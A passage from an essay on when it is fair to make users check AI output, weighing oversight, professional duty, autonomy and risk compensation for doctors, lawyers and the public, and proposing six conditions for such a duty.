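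The second premise is the weakest. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and an overseer can't look up the right answer to those the way a doctor can look up a patient's medicines. Green also mentions child welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A check that catches a third of errors is still better than none, as long as nobody approves the tool on the assumption that the check catches every error.

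Under Green's remedy, an agency would have to publish evidence that a tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval, before using the tool. A hospital could apply the same rule to its drafting tool by measuring how many planted errors its doctors catch before it counts their review as a safeguard. The doctors would still have to read the drafts, because Green's argument is about what an institution may assume and doesn't change each doctor's own duty.

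### Professional duty and free choice

The case for leaving the burden of checking with users is easiest to make for professionals. Doctors and lawyers are paid and trusted to exercise judgement, so they should answer for the result, whatever tools they used. The public seems to agree, since *Large Language Models in Surgery* reports that members of the public are more likely than doctors to hold doctors responsible for errors in AI-assisted care.

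Professionals can reply that they trained to practise medicine or law, not to find rare mistakes in fluent text that is usually right. They are also paid for limited hours, and an employer that cuts those hours because of the tool takes away the time for checking. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that some commentators expect doctors could also become liable for ignoring AI advice once using it is standard practice. These are good reasons to make the employer share the duty of checking, but a patient who trusted the doctor would be right not to accept them as a full excuse.

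For everyone else, autonomy is an argument against makers forcing people to check. Adults may take risks with their own time, money and health, and skipping a check is one such risk. A diner may well prefer an occasional wasted trip to phoning every restaurant. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with their choices.

Mill's principle applies only to risks people take for themselves, so a doctor can't choose speed over certainty on a patient's behalf. It also assumes that people know the risk. Mill thought it right to stop someone from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. Someone on warfarin who takes ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice, without knowing that the two drugs interact, is in the same position. The chatbot would respect their choice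 better by asking what else they take than by saying nothing.

Some users want the responsibility. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) describes people with mental health disorders who used chatbots for support and thought it was up to them to use these tools carefully. The study nevertheless argues that companies should carry more of the burden, because people in need of support shouldn't have to guarantee their own safety. Overruling people's views about their own responsibilities can be paternalistic. But a company can accept more responsibility without taking away any of their choices, for example by fixing errors or paying for harm. The charge of paternalism applies only when the company removes or restricts the tool.

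### Whether protection breeds carelessness

Another argument for leaving the burden with users is that people may take more risks when safeguards make them feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. If the extra risk cancels the protection, the safeguards are pointless. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he concluded that American car safety standards had not reduced deaths because drivers had responded by driving more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, says that later work proved his results wrong.

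The evidence on bicycle helmets is mixed. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had people do laboratory tasks while wearing an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks, although they thought they were only wearing an eye tracker and the helmet couldn't protect them from anything in the tasks. The finding suggests that a sense of safety can affect unrelated behaviour, but it doesn't show that cyclists ride more dangerously when they wear helmets.

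Studies of real cycling have had mixed results. One study, reviewed in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, found that helmets had no effect on speed. Another found that men rode faster with helmets and women didn't. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, reports that allowing for possible risk compensation hardly changed the estimated protection. The reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour.

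The first premise is sometimes true, and the second usually seems false. The first has better support with AI output, since users seem to relax as a tool proves reliable, but their relaxing can cancel out only small improvements. Makers can reduce the effect with safeguards users don't see, such as a rule that corrects a draft before it appears.

Providers can become careless too, because a provider that can count on a doctor to catch mistakes has less reason to fix them. Green's complaint about false security is essentially about risk compensation by institutions, which take less care when they feel protected.

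### What only the user knows, and what careful users lose

Often only the user knows what an output is for. A reader might want a summary of a novel for fun or for an exam, and someone asking about a painkiller might want it for themselves or for a baby. But knowing the purpose doesn't help someone recognise a wrong dose, so it is fairer to ask users to tell the tool about unusual purposes than to expect them to judge whether the answer is good enough. Makers should prepare for common purposes and have the tool ask when the purpose matters.

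*Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for AI liability, would judge users by what they knew or could have known about the tool's risks. A user who deliberately gets around a reasonable safeguard might carry the blame alone, but one who asks an ordinary question and gets a dangerous answer would not.

The last argument is that heavy safeguards are unfair to people who are already careful, because they make a tool less useful to them in order to protect people who don't check. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) describes Reddit users who prepare legal documents with AI. Some set two chatbots to "argue with each other" to find mistakes, and in about a fifth of the posts, people asked Reddit to comment on an answer they had already got from a chatbot. If chatbots refused all legal questions, people who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most.

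Yet these users also show that conscientious people can lack the means to check properly, since neither another chatbot nor a stranger on Reddit is a reliable check on legal advice. The argument succeeds against blanket refusals and long delays, but it is weak against a safeguard that careful people barely notice, such as a link to the text of each law the answer cites.

### One person's lapse and a million drafts

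The two sides are partly addressing different questions. One is whether a person who misses an error is to blame, and the other is whether a provider can rely on a whole population never to miss one. Suppose 10,000 doctors each receive ten dangerous drafts a year and catch 99% of them. Each doctor has an excellent record, but about 1,000 dangerous replies still go out. A doctor who missed an error could have caught it and may deserve blame. But the provider could have predicted the 1,000 errors, and blaming the doctors won't prevent a similar number next year.

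A lawyer who files an invented case can be at fault even if the tool that produced it is badly designed. The lawyer could have looked the case up in two minutes, and the maker could have had the tool search for every citation in a legal database and mark those it didn't find. Both precautions were easy, and neither party's failure excuses the other's. A lawyer who skipped the check would have been just as careless with a better tool, even if that tool had caught the error.

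More moral blame for the maker doesn't mean less for the lawyer. On Sterz and colleagues' account, two people can both be responsible for the same harm if each had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it. Dividing compensation can suggest otherwise, because a jury has to make the shares add up to 100%.

### When a duty to check is fair

The arguments that survive these tests suggest six conditions for a fair duty to check. Four come from the capacity argument: users must know a check is needed and have the skill, time and sources to make it. They must also be able to reject the output without penalty, because otherwise finding an error does them no good. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let wrong output through. Finally, users should share the benefit, since it's unfair for one person to do the checking while another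 gets the savings.

| Condition | Doctor clearing a full inbox | Lawyer filing a brief | Member of the public reading a search summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a check is needed | Yes | Yes | In general, but not for which answers |
| Has the skill | Yes | Yes | For opening hours, but rarely for drug advice |
| Has the time | Often not | Usually | For a few answers |
| Has the sources | Yes, if the record is easy to open | Yes | Links, which may not reveal the error |
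| Can reject the output without penalty | Only by finding time to write the reply | Yes | Yes |
| Shares in the benefit | Only if the hospital doesn't fill the saved time | Yes | Yes, a little |

Some of these conditions matter more than others. Users who lack the skill or the sources to detect an error can't have a duty to detect it, though they may still have a duty not to rely on the answer. Sharing in the benefit matters less. A doctor whose hospital keeps all the savings has a fair complaint against the hospital, but still owes the patient a safe reply. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) adds that a tool saves its user time only if prompting, checking and repairing take less effort than the old way of working. If they take more, the employer is asking for extra work.

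For the doctor, the problem is mostly time. Suppose it takes two minutes to read a message, the record and the draft properly, and the hospital allows one hour for 60 messages. The doctor has time to check any single draft but not all 60, so the capacity argument applies to the whole inbox even though it gave no excuse for a single draft. The hospital can't fairly demand 60 careful checks in that hour.

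If a hospital gives a doctor one hour to check messages, it can fairly ask the doctor to deal with the most dangerous ones first, send nothing unread and report that the rest are waiting. Waiting can also harm patients, and the hospital is responsible for that harm because it set the limit. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* similarly says that healthcare organisations may share liability if they deploy unsafe tools, don't train their staff or don't provide enough oversight.

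Lawyers can fairly be asked to check that a case exists. They know that chatbots invent cases, they have databases to search, and they lose nothing by leaving out a citation they can't find, so courts are right to be strict. Checking that a real case supports the argument takes longer, but it is the work the client is paying for. A junior lawyer whose boss hands over a draft at 11 p.m. and wants it filed by midnight has less time and less freedom to refuse, so the boss deserves much of the blame for any mistakes that get through. People who represent themselves can often look up whether a case exists, but it would be unfair to expect them to judge how well it fits their own.

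Someone who reads a search summary about a restaurant could easily check it. If only their own evening is at stake, checking is prudent, but they don't owe it to anyone. For the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, a typical reader lacks the skill to check the answer and may not know it needs checking. It's unfair to expect them to find the error, but fair to expect them to follow a clear instruction to ask a pharmacist before taking the tablets.

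Readers owe more care when a mistake would hurt someone else. Suppose someone sees the false summary about Anna Mae's and wants to tell a local group with 500 members that the bakery is closing. They can phone the bakery or look at its page first, which takes a minute, and they lose nothing by not posting. Google should have prevented the error, but the person posting still has a duty to check the claim first.
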